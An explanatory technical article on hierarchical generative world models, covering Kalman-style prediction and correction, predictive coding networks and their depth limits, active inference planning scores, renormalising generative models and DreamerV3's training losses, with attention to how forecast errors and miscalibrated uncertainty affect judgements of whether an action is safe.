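# Hierarchical generative world models in AI and their use in predicting harm

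## What a hierarchical world model is

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action, and corrects its estimate when new observations arrive. A robot can use one to compare several movements before making any of them. A hierarchical world model has several levels, and its higher levels hold information that is more abstract or changes more slowly. For example, a higher level might represent which room the robot is in, while a lower level represents the angle of its wrist. Engineers use world models to plan, to train agents without real trials, and to screen proposed actions for danger. Screening requires the most accurate predictions, since a forecast good enough to win a video game may still be too poor to decide whether an action is safe.

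*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, defines a world model by its function, as a learned system that predicts the consequences of actions for use in learning, planning, simulation or safety assessment. This definition suits questions about harm because it links the model to the decisions that depend on it.

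### The parts, and what a world model is not

A machine never has access to the full state of its environment, which includes every position, speed and friction coefficient, even those of objects hidden from view, such as a cyclist behind a van. It receives a stream of observations, such as camera frames. An encoder, a neural network, turns each observation into a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises what the model has observed so far. A predictor takes the latent state and a proposed action and outputs the next latent state, or a probability distribution over next latent states. Some models add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an observation so that people can see the forecast as a picture.

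*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls the decoder "a design choice rather than a requirement" and adds a recurrent state $h_t$ that carries history forward. This state is useful because a single frame does not show how fast a ball is moving or what rolled behind a wall a second ago. At each step, the model computes $h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ from the previous recurrent state, latent state and action. The predictor then estimates the latent state before the new observation $x_t$ arrives, giving the prior $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. Once $x_t$ arrives, the encoder gives an updated estimate, the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.

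To predict several steps ahead, the model feeds each predicted latent state back into the predictor together with the next action, producing a sequence called a rollout. A fifty-step rollout may contain fifty predictions based on one real observation. A planner can use rollouts to search over many action sequences, execute the first few actions of the best one, observe the result, and plan again. This procedure is called model predictive control.

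*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets two conditions for a good model of this kind in environments without randomness. The encoder should recover all the information about the environment's state, and predicting from an encoded state should agree with encoding what happens next. If $e$ is the encoder and $f$ the predictor, the agreement condition is $f(e(x_t), a_t) = e(x_{t+1})$. Agreement alone is not enough, because an encoder that maps every image to zero, paired with a predictor that always outputs zero, satisfies the equation but carries no information. This is the extreme case of collapse, a training failure in which the latent state becomes easy to predict because it has lost the information that matters.

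A world model is easy to confuse with a policy or a value function. When a car approaches an icy bridge, a policy maps its situation to an action, such as braking. A value function estimates how well the trip will turn out, as a single number or a distribution. A world model predicts where the car is likely to be if it brakes, steers or does neither. One network may perform all three functions, but Wang and colleagues distinguish them because an error in any of them can cause a crash. The car can crash because the forecast was wrong, or because the forecast was right but the cost function that scores the outcomes was badly specified.

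A hand-built simulator also predicts consequences, but engineers write its equations and can state where those equations hold. A learned model's predictions depend on what its training data covered and how well it generalises beyond that data. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also distinguishes world models from video generators that produce plausible pictures without maintaining a stable internal state. A clip of a car crossing the bridge may look convincing but give no information about what would have happened if the car had braked.

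### Predicting and correcting

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, shows the basic cycle in its simplest form. Suppose a cart runs along a straight track. The filter uses the cart's last known position and speed to predict that the cart is now at 10 metres, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 metres). A sensor gives a reading of 13 metres, with a variance of 1. The prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the observation, is 3 metres.

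The filter has to decide how far to move from 10 towards 13. It computes a gain, the predicted variance divided by the sum of both variances:

$$K = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

The corrected position is $10 + 0.8 \times 3 = 12.4$ metres, and the corrected variance is $(1 - 0.8) \times 4 = 0.8$. The new estimate is closer to the sensor reading than to the prediction because the sensor is more precise, and it is more certain than either alone.

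With a poor sensor, of variance 16, the gain falls to 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 10.6, with a variance of 3.2. With the good sensor but a very confident prediction, of variance 0.25, the gain and the estimate are the same, but the estimate's variance is 0.2. The ratio of the two variances therefore determines how far the estimate moves toward the measurement, and their absolute size determines how certain the estimate is. If a model's prediction variance is much too small, good evidence will change the estimate little, and the estimate will still be given high certainty.

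The cycle then repeats. If the cart rolls forward 2 metres and the motion adds a variance of 3.2, the next prediction is 14.4 metres with a variance of 4. Without another reading, the variance grows to 7.2 after the next step and 10.4 after the one following. A rollout also has no new observations, so nothing in it reduces the uncertainty.

These formulas are exact only for linear motion and bell-shaped noise. The general rule is Bayesian. The agent carries its old belief forward through the dynamics, then multiplies it by the likelihood of the new observation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives this rule as the standard for the whole agent-environment loop, and learned world models approximate it. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience, trains its prior and posterior to agree. Predictive coding, a theory of the brain that also inspired a class of neural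 networks, repeats the exchange of predictions and errors at each level of a hierarchy. Most such networks have no explicit gain to inspect, and the balance between expectation and evidence is encoded in millions of learned weights.

### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

The word covers three different designs, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

In the weakest sense, a model is hierarchical if it has many layers of computation. A deep network computes edges from pixels, shapes from edges and objects from shapes. It does this within one time step, and the intermediate numbers are not estimates with their own prior and posterior. Nearly every modern neural network is hierarchical in this sense, so the label conveys very little.

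A model with several levels of latent variables has two or more latent states, each partly dependent on the one above. For two levels the structure is

$$p(x, z_1, z_2) = p(z_2)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)\,p(x \mid z_1)$$

where $x$ is the observation. The upper state $z_2$ might encode that the scene is a kitchen, and the lower state $z_1$ where the cups and knives are. Knowing that it is a kitchen changes what the model should expect of the objects, and a glimpse of a stove should raise the probability of a kitchen. Time need not enter at all; a generator of still images can have this structure.

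The levels of a hierarchical world model advance at different rates. A level's stride is the number of steps on the level below that one of its own steps covers. Suppose a lower level predicts ten frames a second and the level above it has a stride of 30. A one-minute forecast then takes 600 predictions on the lower level but only 20 on the upper level, where errors have far fewer chances to compound. The upper level also needs a description of what the agent does during each three-second step. This description is called a macro-action, a short vector that represents a sequence of basic actions. Because the upper level predicts only one state every three seconds, it can miss brief events, such as a hand entering and leaving the path of a robot arm.

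Hierarchical planning is distinct from hierarchical world models, though it is often used with them. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2020) describes a system from 1990 in which one network proposed a sequence of subgoals and another predicted the cost of getting from each start to each goal. The plans were hierarchical, but the second network predicted only costs, not future states, so it was closer to a value function than to a world model.

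### "Generative", strictly and loosely

In the strict sense, a generative model can produce observations, or a probability distribution over them, from its latent state, as a model with a decoder does. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is not generative in this sense, because it learns to predict the latent representation of the next observation rather than the observation itself. Yann LeCun, who proposed the design in 2022, argues that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail such as lighting and texture. The Shanghai team agree that pixel-perfect reconstruction should not be the goal, but they value reconstruction as a way to find out what information the compressed state has lost.

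JEPAs nonetheless belong with generative world models in any discussion of predicted harm, because planners use both in the same way. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for instance, the planner encodes the present observation and the goal, rolls the latent state forward under a candidate plan, and scores the plan using the final predicted state. This process produces no image, so a person who wants to check whether the forecast includes an obstacle must train a probe, a small network that reads a known quantity such as position from the frozen model's latent state.

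### Which errors matter for safety

A prediction is safety-relevant if an error in it could change the judgement that an action is safe. Most prediction errors could not. For example, getting the colour of parked cars wrong would not change whether driving past them is judged safe, but missing an open door could.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that has passed out of view. The latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. They call an error decision-critical if it changes which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank, how much risk they carry, how narrow the predicted margin is, or which action the planner selects. Their test compares a reference model $M$ with an altered model $M'$ and returns 1 if any of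 these differs, and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the planner and the candidate plans as well as the model, so a model has no fixed safety score that applies across systems. The test is also hard to apply in deployment because it needs a trustworthy reference, and the only perfect one is the real environment, which reveals the outcome of the action taken but not of the alternatives.

An error in the stated uncertainty can change a decision even when the central estimate is right. Suppose a barrier stands at 14 metres on the cart's track. With the corrected estimate of 12.4 and a variance of 0.8, the chance that the cart is already past the barrier is about 3.7 percent. If the filter had wrongly reported a variance of 0.2, the chance would appear to be about 0.02 percent. A rule that stops the cart whenever the risk exceeds 1 percent would stop it with the correct variance but not with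 the wrong one.

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as whether a die will land on six. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If its training data include only dry roads, for example, its forecasts of braking on ice are unreliable, even if they look precise. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Schmidhuber's retrospective describes an agent that earns reward wherever its world model predicts badly. Such an agent may get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, because the uncertainty there is aleatoric and the errors stay high even though there is nothing to learn. His 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error.

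A Kalman filter can be wrong without reporting any more uncertainty. Suppose the sensor had given 30 metres instead of 13. That reading is about nine standard deviations from the filter's prediction, so the motion model or the sensor is almost certainly wrong. The filter would still move its estimate to 26 metres and report a variance of 0.8, as before, because its formulas treat both variances as known. It would give no warning unless its designer had added one.

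### Origins

The idea that perception involves inference goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. He held that the senses don't provide enough information to determine what is there, so the mind makes what Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, describes as smart bets. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in which they can try out actions before taking them. At a 1990 conference, Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, presented a pair of recurrent neural networks. The model network learned to predict all of the agent's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and the controller adjusted its actions to reduce the pain. He also listed hazards, including that the model might be wrong and that a controller stuck on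 one action would prevent the model from learning about the alternatives. At the same conference, Thrun, Moller and Linden, in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, presented an early form of model predictive control and credited the pairing of world model and controller to work from 1987 to 1989. They also suggested shortening the look-ahead whenever the model's error was large.

The modern revival began with Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. In one of their experiments an agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. An encoder compressed each frame to 64 numbers, a recurrent network predicted a distribution over the next 64 and whether the agent would die, and a controller with only 1,088 parameters trained entirely inside this learned game. Transferred to the real one, it survived for about 1,100 time steps, well above the 750 that counted as a solution.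 (The encoder worked on one frame at a time, as Oh points out, so each new encoding simply replaced the predicted one: in Kalman terms, a gain of 1.)

Success depended heavily on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. At the lowest setting, 0.1, the monsters in the learned game stopped shooting. The controller averaged 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in that game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 of an agent acting at random. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder, and the controller averaged 918 steps in it and 1,092 in the real game.

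## Networks that pass predictions down and errors up

Predictive coding began as a theory of vision. In 1999 the computational neuroscientists Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and that the lower area sends back only the error in that prediction. This could explain why some cells respond less to a line when it extends beyond the patch of the visual field they cover. The surroundings make the line predictable, so there is little error to send.

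Engineers later turned the theory into a method for training artificial networks. These networks have several levels of latent states, but most have no time steps or actions, so they are not world models by themselves. They do provide a procedure for reconciling predictions from higher levels with evidence from lower ones, which any world model with several levels of latent states also needs.

### Settling, then learning

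Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, sets out the standard form. Level 0 holds the input, such as the pixels of an image, and levels 1 to $L$ hold latent states $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(L)}$. The weights $W^{(l)}$ turn the state of level $l+1$ into a prediction of level $l$, which leaves a prediction error:

$$\varepsilon^{(l)} = x^{(l)} - f(a^{(l)}), \qquad a^{(l)} = W^{(l)} x^{(l+1)}$$

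where $f$ is a simple function applied to each number. The network's energy is half the sum of all the squared errors:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \lVert \varepsilon^{(l)} \rVert^2$$

For each input, the network first holds its weights fixed and adjusts its states to reduce the energy. With a step size $\lambda$, and with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, each state changes by

$$x^{(l)} \leftarrow x^{(l)} - \lambda \left( \varepsilon^{(l)} - W^{(l-1)\top} \left[ f'(a^{(l-1)}) \odot \varepsilon^{(l-1)} \right] \right)$$

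The first term in the brackets pulls the state towards the value that the level above predicted. (The top level has nothing above it, so its first term is zero.) The second term pushes the state towards a value that would better predict the level below. Once the states have settled, the weights take one small step, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$W^{(l)} \leftarrow W^{(l)} + \eta \left[ f'(a^{(l)}) \odot \varepsilon^{(l)} \right] x^{(l+1)\top}$$

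A one-number case shows both phases. Suppose the input is 3, the level above predicts a state of 1, the two variances are equal, the weight is 1 and $f$ is the identity. The energy is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(3-x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$. The state starts at 1, where the error from below is 2 and the error from above is 0, so a step size of 0.25 moves it to 1.5. The errors are now 1.5 and 0.5, and the next step moves the state by a quarter of their difference, to 1.75, and the one after that to 1.875. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, where both errors equal 1 and cancel. A Kalman filter with equal variances would reach 2 in one step. With a step size above 1, each step would overshoot by more than the last.

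The weight then rises from 1 to 1.2. The increase is the learning rate of 0.1 multiplied by the state of 2 and the error of 1 that the weight connects. The same state now predicts an input of 2.4 instead of 2, and the energy falls from 1 to 0.68.

This weight update is local, because it uses only the activity at one end of a connection and the error at the other. Stenlund points out that the state update is less local, since each unit needs a weighted sum of errors from many units in the level below. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, carries the output error back through every layer and must store each layer's results from the forward pass until the error reaches that layer.

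The simple form settles on a single value with no variance, which is a serious gap for decisions about safety. A fuller version divides each squared error by an assumed variance, so that a precise sensor outweighs a vague expectation. But its result is still a single value, which is not enough to calculate the chance that a cart has passed a barrier. A large leftover energy shows that the network explained an input badly, but it is not a probability.

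### Why the settled errors resemble backpropagation's

Many recent papers reverse the direction of prediction. Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh (2026) do so in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* because the forward direction is more familiar to deep learning researchers. Each layer in their networks predicts the next, from the image towards the label. Training fixes the image at one end and the correct label at the other while the layers between them settle. Most research on depth trains classifiers of this kind, so its results concern the learning rule and provide little evidence about how well a deep network would generate an image or forecast an event.

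In the reversed form, let $z_i$ be the state of layer $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ the difference between $z_i$ and its prediction from the layer before, and $J_i$ the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's prediction with respect to $z_i$. A settled state no longer moves, so the two pulls on it are equal: $\varepsilon_i = J_i^\top \varepsilon_{i+1}$. Applying this rule layer by layer gives

$$\varepsilon_i = J_i^\top J_{i+1}^\top \cdots J_{L-1}^\top \, \varepsilon_L$$

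Backpropagation multiplies the output error by the same chain of derivatives, but a predictive coding network reaches the result through repeated exchanges between neighbouring layers.

The match is only approximate in a small network, because the states and the output error change during settling. In the earlier example, the forward prediction of a single hidden unit is 1, the label is 3 and both weights are 1. Backpropagation assigns an error of 2 to both the output and the hidden unit, whereas the settled network has an error of 1 at each. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) uses the relation that, for linear networks, the settled energy equals the ordinary squared-error loss divided by a factor $s$. With one hidden layer and output weights $w$, this factor is $1 + \lVert w \rVert^2$. In the example, the loss is 2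 and $s$ is 2, so the energy is 1.

### Why depth is hard

A network usually starts with a forward pass that sets each hidden layer to its predicted value, so only the output has an error. The first settling step moves the last hidden layer by an amount proportional to the step size $\lambda$. This creates an error at that layer, which moves the layer before it on the second step. A layer $k$ layers before the output therefore receives its first signal at step $k$, with a size proportional to $\lambda^k$. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the signal ten layers back is about a million times smaller than the output error, ignoring the derivatives.

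More settling steps only partly help. In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) distinguish this early decay from a second problem that remains after the network has settled. The settled errors fade with depth if the matrices in the chain of derivatives tend to shrink what they multiply, and can explode if the matrices tend to enlarge it. Adding layers also slows settling.

*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) introduced muPC, which rescales a network's weights according to its size to keep activity stable. Networks of more than 100 layers trained with muPC needed little tuning and performed competitively on simple classification tasks, such as recognizing the handwritten digits in MNIST. Mohammadi and Ororbia attribute much of this success to skip connections, which carry activity forward past intermediate layers. In their 64-layer test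 of muPC, the error took thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers. A network trained this way can classify well while many of its layers hardly learn.

ePC, by Goemaere and colleagues, rewrites the settling problem in different variables. The solutions stay the same but the network reaches them faster. The cost is that layers need information from beyond their neighbours, so ePC gives up the locality that made predictive coding attractive in the first place.

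Error highways keep the ordinary weight update and add direct connections from the output error to the hidden layers. Each connection is a fixed random matrix that acts at every settling step, so its effect does not decay with distance. Mohammadi and Ororbia tested networks 128 units wide, without skip connections, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 10.

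| Layers | MNIST, plain predictive coding | MNIST, highways | MNIST, backpropagation | Fashion-MNIST, plain predictive coding | Fashion-MNIST, highways | Fashion-MNIST, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 88.6 |
| 16 | 35.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 42.2 | 84.6 | 88.3 |
| 32 | 13.4 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 17.8 | 85.1 | 87.7 |
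| 64 | 12.5 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 12.6 | 83.2 | 85.4 |
| 128 | 12.8 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 12.4 | 82.1 | 85.6 |

The highways solve the problem of getting a signal to the early layers. When Mohammadi and Ororbia reduced their strength towards zero in a 64-layer network, accuracy fell back to near chance. But no method did better with 128 layers than with 4, and these datasets are too easy to show whether a deep predictive coding network can learn something a shallow one cannot. The extra connections also shift the point at which the states settle, so the settled errors no longer follow the chain of errors that backpropagation computes.

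Fayyazi and colleagues also send the output error straight to each hidden layer, but they multiply it by the chain of derivatives instead of a random matrix. In linear networks with one hidden layer, this reproduces predictive coding exactly. With eight layers, the two methods settled at points that differed by about 0.01. Moving the output towards its target in several small stages reduced such differences, and the resulting networks were about as accurate as those trained with predictive coding on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

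### What width changes

Innocenti and colleagues proved that, for linear residual networks (which have skip connections) with suitably scaled weights, the relative difference between the gradients of predictive coding and backpropagation shrinks in proportion to $L/N$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $N$ is the width. The standard scaling used in most software lacks this property and makes the network's output grow without limit as the width increases.

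They then compared the two sets of gradients in nonlinear networks, including a ten-layer image classifier on the large ImageNet dataset and a small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text. The gradients pointed in almost the same direction when the networks were much wider than they were deep and the states had settled. This is good evidence that a mostly local rule can approximate backpropagation in modern architectures, but each run lasted only 100 training steps, so it doesn't show that the rule can train them to a useful standard. The deepest models also needed up to 100,000 settling steps to converge, and predictive coding is about as fast as backpropagation on graphics processors only when the number of settling steps is close to the number of layers.

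The result also weakens one of the main arguments for predictive coding. Mohammadi and Ororbia cite studies in which it outperformed backpropagation at continual learning, which is learning from a changing stream of data without losing earlier skills. But a network that computes nearly the same gradients as backpropagation should learn in nearly the same way. Innocenti and colleagues identify one case where predictive coding learns faster, in deep, narrow networks with small initial weights, but they find that it becomes unstable as width and depth grow. Innocenti writes in a thesis that the advantages claimed for the method "have not been consistently observed". Another stable scaling might preserve some of them, but nobody has yet found one. Hardware is a better argument for locality, because all the layers can update their weights at once and an analog chip might settle physically instead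 of simulating every step.

### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this approach from perception to action. An agent uses the same generative model to infer the present state and choose what to do next. For observations it already has, it minimises variational free energy, which is complexity (how far its beliefs have moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well they explain the observations). The energy of a predictive coding network is a simple version of this quantity.

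A plan's observations lie in the future, so the agent uses an expected free energy instead. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, give a one-step form that for a single kind of observation reduces to

$$G(k) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o \mid k) \,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{pref}}(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid k)}\big[H(p(o \mid s))\big] - N(k)$$

The first term, called risk, measures how far the outcomes $o$ predicted under plan $k$ differ from a preferred distribution of outcomes. The second, ambiguity, is the average randomness of the observations once the hidden state $s$ is known. The last term, $N(k)$, is the information the plan is expected to give about the model's parameters. The agent selects plans with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha G(k)}$, so with a larger $\alpha$ it favours the plan with the lowest score more strongly.

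Risk in this formula measures how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred distribution, not the probability of harm. Suppose a delivery robot's preferred distribution has 99 percent safe arrivals and 1 percent collisions. A route with a predicted 10 percent chance of collision has a risk of about 0.145 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms), and a route with a 2 percent chance has a risk of about 0.004. If the ambiguity is equal and the robot would gain 0.2 nats more information from the first route, that route gets the better score despite being more dangerous. Changing the preferred collision rate to 0.01 percent widens the gap in risk to about 0.51 nats, so the safer route scores better. Under the original preference, a route that is certain to avoid collisions has a risk of 0.010, which is worse than the 2 percent route, because it matches the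 preferred distribution less closely. An engineer who wants a firm limit on collisions would have to impose it separately.

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested a related score in an agent that learned a neural world model from scratch, with continuous actions and no learned policy. In its tenth episode, the agent kept a pendulum upright 75 percent of the time. PETS, a planner that uses an ensemble of neural networks, managed 27 percent, even with an exploration bonus tuned for each task. On a cart that balances a pole, the figures were 89 and 42 percent. On a two-link swinging arm, the agent held the tip above a target height 21 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for PETS. On a fourth task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, none of the methods could be distinguished from random actions.

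The agent needed the information terms to reach its goals on the pendulum and the arm. Without them, it never reached either goal in its tenth episode, because every plan it could simulate looked equally good until the goal came within its planning horizon. With them, it first went to the states where its model was most uncertain, such as a fast-spinning pendulum. This is a sensible way to learn in a simulator, but on a physical machine it would lead the agent into conditions where its forecasts are least reliable.

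None of the methods succeeded when Nuijten and de Vries put walls close to the cart, a failure that bears directly on predicting harm. The smooth world model could not represent the sudden stop at a wall, and steps involving walls made up 18 percent of the data but 62 percent of the error in predicted velocity. The model also updated only every 100 steps, so a surprising collision might not change the agent's plans until well after it happened. In preliminary tests of a hierarchy in which upper levels set goals for lower ones, a third level did not learn within 100 episodes. Upper levels make fewer decisions than the levels below them, so they have less data to learn from.

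### Renormalising generative models

In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) built a different kind of hierarchy for active inference. Their renormalising generative models use lists of discrete states and tables of probabilities instead of neural networks. The name comes from physics, where renormalisation replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest.

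For a 32-by-32 image of a digit, the method describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of a few standard patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern to one of seven values. It then joins four neighbouring blocks into a group and numbers each distinct combination that occurs in the training images. That number is the group's state. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, a pair of binary variables that goes through (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) has states 1, 2, 2 and 3. The method keeps combining groups in the same way until one state describes the whole image.

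For video, the model also records which state follows which. A path is a label that selects a rule for these transitions. One path is enough if every state has a single successor, but a state that can lead to two others requires a second path. Each group passes its state and path up once every two steps, so the next level has a stride of 2. Each higher state then predicts the starting state and path of the groups below it. Every lower group has only one parent, which keeps the tables small. Because their levels advance at different rates, these models are hierarchical world models in the full sense once their paths include actions.

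The published version of *From pixels to planning* (2025) reports 95.1 percent accuracy on MNIST. The method built the model's structure from 13 examples of each digit, then refined it on the informative images among 10,000. The model also measured how well it explained each image. On the better-explained half, accuracy was 99.8 percent, which implies about 90.4 percent on the other half. A system could use such a measure to avoid acting on inputs that its model explains badly. But the test used only digits, so it does not show whether the measure would detect an unfamiliar kind of object.

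The video demonstrations were small. The model generated 128 frames from 64 frames of a dove flapping its wings, and when it received only a quarter of the picture, it filled in the rest by the sixth frame. It also followed a robin's movements through four missing frames. In both cases the model had learned from the clip it was tested on, so the demonstrations show recall and completion more than prediction of new events. A third model learned from images of a ball on a chaotic path and continued to produce plausible motion after the images became uninformative. In a chaotic system, a plausible path can soon be far from the true one, so it would not be safe to rely on such a forecast to decide whether something will hit the ball.

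In a demonstration with a simple version of the video game Pong, the method selected 1,024 of 21,280 frames of random play, keeping only sequences that started from a rewarded outcome, ended in a hit and contained no misses. It built the model in about 18 seconds. Friston and colleagues describe the result as one-shot learning of expert play. The method is efficient because the model represents only paths that lead to reward, but this also means the model has no examples from which to predict a miss. A model trained this way might choose good moves in familiar situations, but it could not compare the ways an action might go wrong.

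Friston and colleagues chose not to benchmark their examples, saying that they aimed to maximise model evidence, not performance. Yet they call their methods generally more sample-efficient than existing ones, a claim that needs benchmarks to support it. Zaghw and colleagues have since translated the original programs into Python and reproduced three demonstrations, including the Pong-like game and a simulated drone. They say that this confirms the translation but does not independently validate the framework, and they list benchmarking as future work. *SPM* (2025), a retrospective on the software package that contains the original programs, also leaves scaling beyond "minimal proofs-of-principle" to future work.

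These models are easier to inspect than neural networks. An engineer can look up which patterns a state stands for and what can follow it, without training a probe. But even the digit model has about a thousand states at its second level, which generate more than 6,000 at the first, and these states stand for numbered patterns of pixels rather than concepts such as "pedestrian". The programs also depart from the published equations. For instance, the equations allow degrees of belief throughout, but the routine that builds the hierarchy assigns each moment to exactly one state and passes that state up as certain. An auditor would have to examine the code as well as the equations to find this out.

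## Learning to simulate an environment from video and actions

Most world models for games and robots use a trained encoder to estimate the latent state in a single pass, whereas a predictive coding network can take thousands of update steps to find its latent states.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, with the same training settings. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a 2018 design that combines a recurrent memory with a latent state sampled from a predicted distribution.

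### One step of DreamerV3

Suppose the agent is playing Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, dig for materials and craft tools. Its character has just stepped towards the mouth of a cave. The model then performs five operations:

1. The memory $h_t$ takes in the previous latent state and the step forward.
2. From the memory alone, the dynamics predictor computes the prior $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$.
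3. The game returns the observation $x_t$, which consists of an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the inventory, and the character's health, hunger and breath.
4. The encoder combines the memory and the observation into the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, and the model draws a sample $z_t$ from it.
5. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, three small networks reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue.

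The latent state is a list of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, 64 in the Minecraft version. The prior can therefore assign 70 percent probability to an empty cave and 30 percent to a cave with a monster, whereas a single bell curve would have to peak somewhere in between. Each rollout samples one of these outcomes, so rollouts from the same state can end differently.

### The three losses

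DreamerV3 trains the whole world model to minimise one sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rep}}$$

The prediction loss is large when the reconstruction, the predicted reward $r_t$ or the predicted continuation $c_t$ is wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

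The dynamics loss and the representation loss both compare the posterior $q$ with the prior $p$. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\Vert\, p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\Vert\, \mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) marks the distribution that training treats as fixed. In active inference terms, the prediction loss corresponds to accuracy and the KL losses to complexity, so their sum is a modified variational free energy.

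Suppose one latent variable records whether a gate is open. The prior assigns a 10 percent probability to the gate being open, and the encoder, which has access to the frame, assigns 90 percent. The divergence is 1.76 nats, and training can reduce it by changing either probability. The dynamics loss raises the prior's 10 percent, which improves the forecast. The representation loss lowers the encoder's 90 percent, which makes the state easier to predict but a less accurate record of the frame.

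With equal weights, a poor predictor could pull the encoder away from the evidence early in training. Weights of 1 and 0.1 train the predictor to match the encoder ten times more strongly than the reverse. The weaker representation loss, which trains the encoder, is still useful because the predictor draws each latent variable independently given $h_t$. If one variable recorded whether a monster is present and another recorded where it stands, independent draws could produce a position without a monster. The representation loss favours encodings that are easier to predict with independent draws. The best strength for this loss used to depend on the environment, since detailed 3D scenes contain much that an agent can ignore, while a single pixel may matter in a simple game. Hafner and colleagues found that a small weight combined with "free bits" worked for both.

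The $\max(1, \cdot)$ in both formulas implements free bits, without which the model could bring the divergence to zero by collapsing. Both losses are constant when the divergence is below 1 nat, so only the prediction loss continues to change the model there. This removes the incentive for the last stage of collapse, while reconstruction gives the model a reason to keep information. Performance fell much more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping the latent state than when they did the same with the reward and value losses.

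However, reconstruction gives more weight to things that fill more of the image. A distant hazard that covers four of the 4,096 pixels makes up about 0.1 percent of the image, so leaving it out would hardly raise the loss unless the hazard also affected the reward.

The threshold can also distort probabilities. Suppose the only uncertain thing in a scene is whether a monster will appear, which happens 5 percent of the time, and the encoder always detects it. An accurate forecast of 5 percent gets a penalty of 3 nats when the monster appears and the minimum of 1 nat when it does not, an average of 1.10. A forecast of 40 percent always gets the minimum penalty of 1 nat, so training pushes the model toward it. The distortion disappears if other uncertain things in the scene already contribute more than 1 nat. Still, an engineer would need a separate check before treating the frequency of an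 accident in DreamerV3's rollouts as its probability.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

DreamerV3's policy, called the actor, learns entirely from predicted latent states. Each rollout starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the memory updates, and the model draws the next latent state from the prior, since no observation is available. The model then predicts the reward for that state and whether the episode continues. After about 15 steps the rollout ends, and a value function, called the critic, estimates the reward that would have followed.

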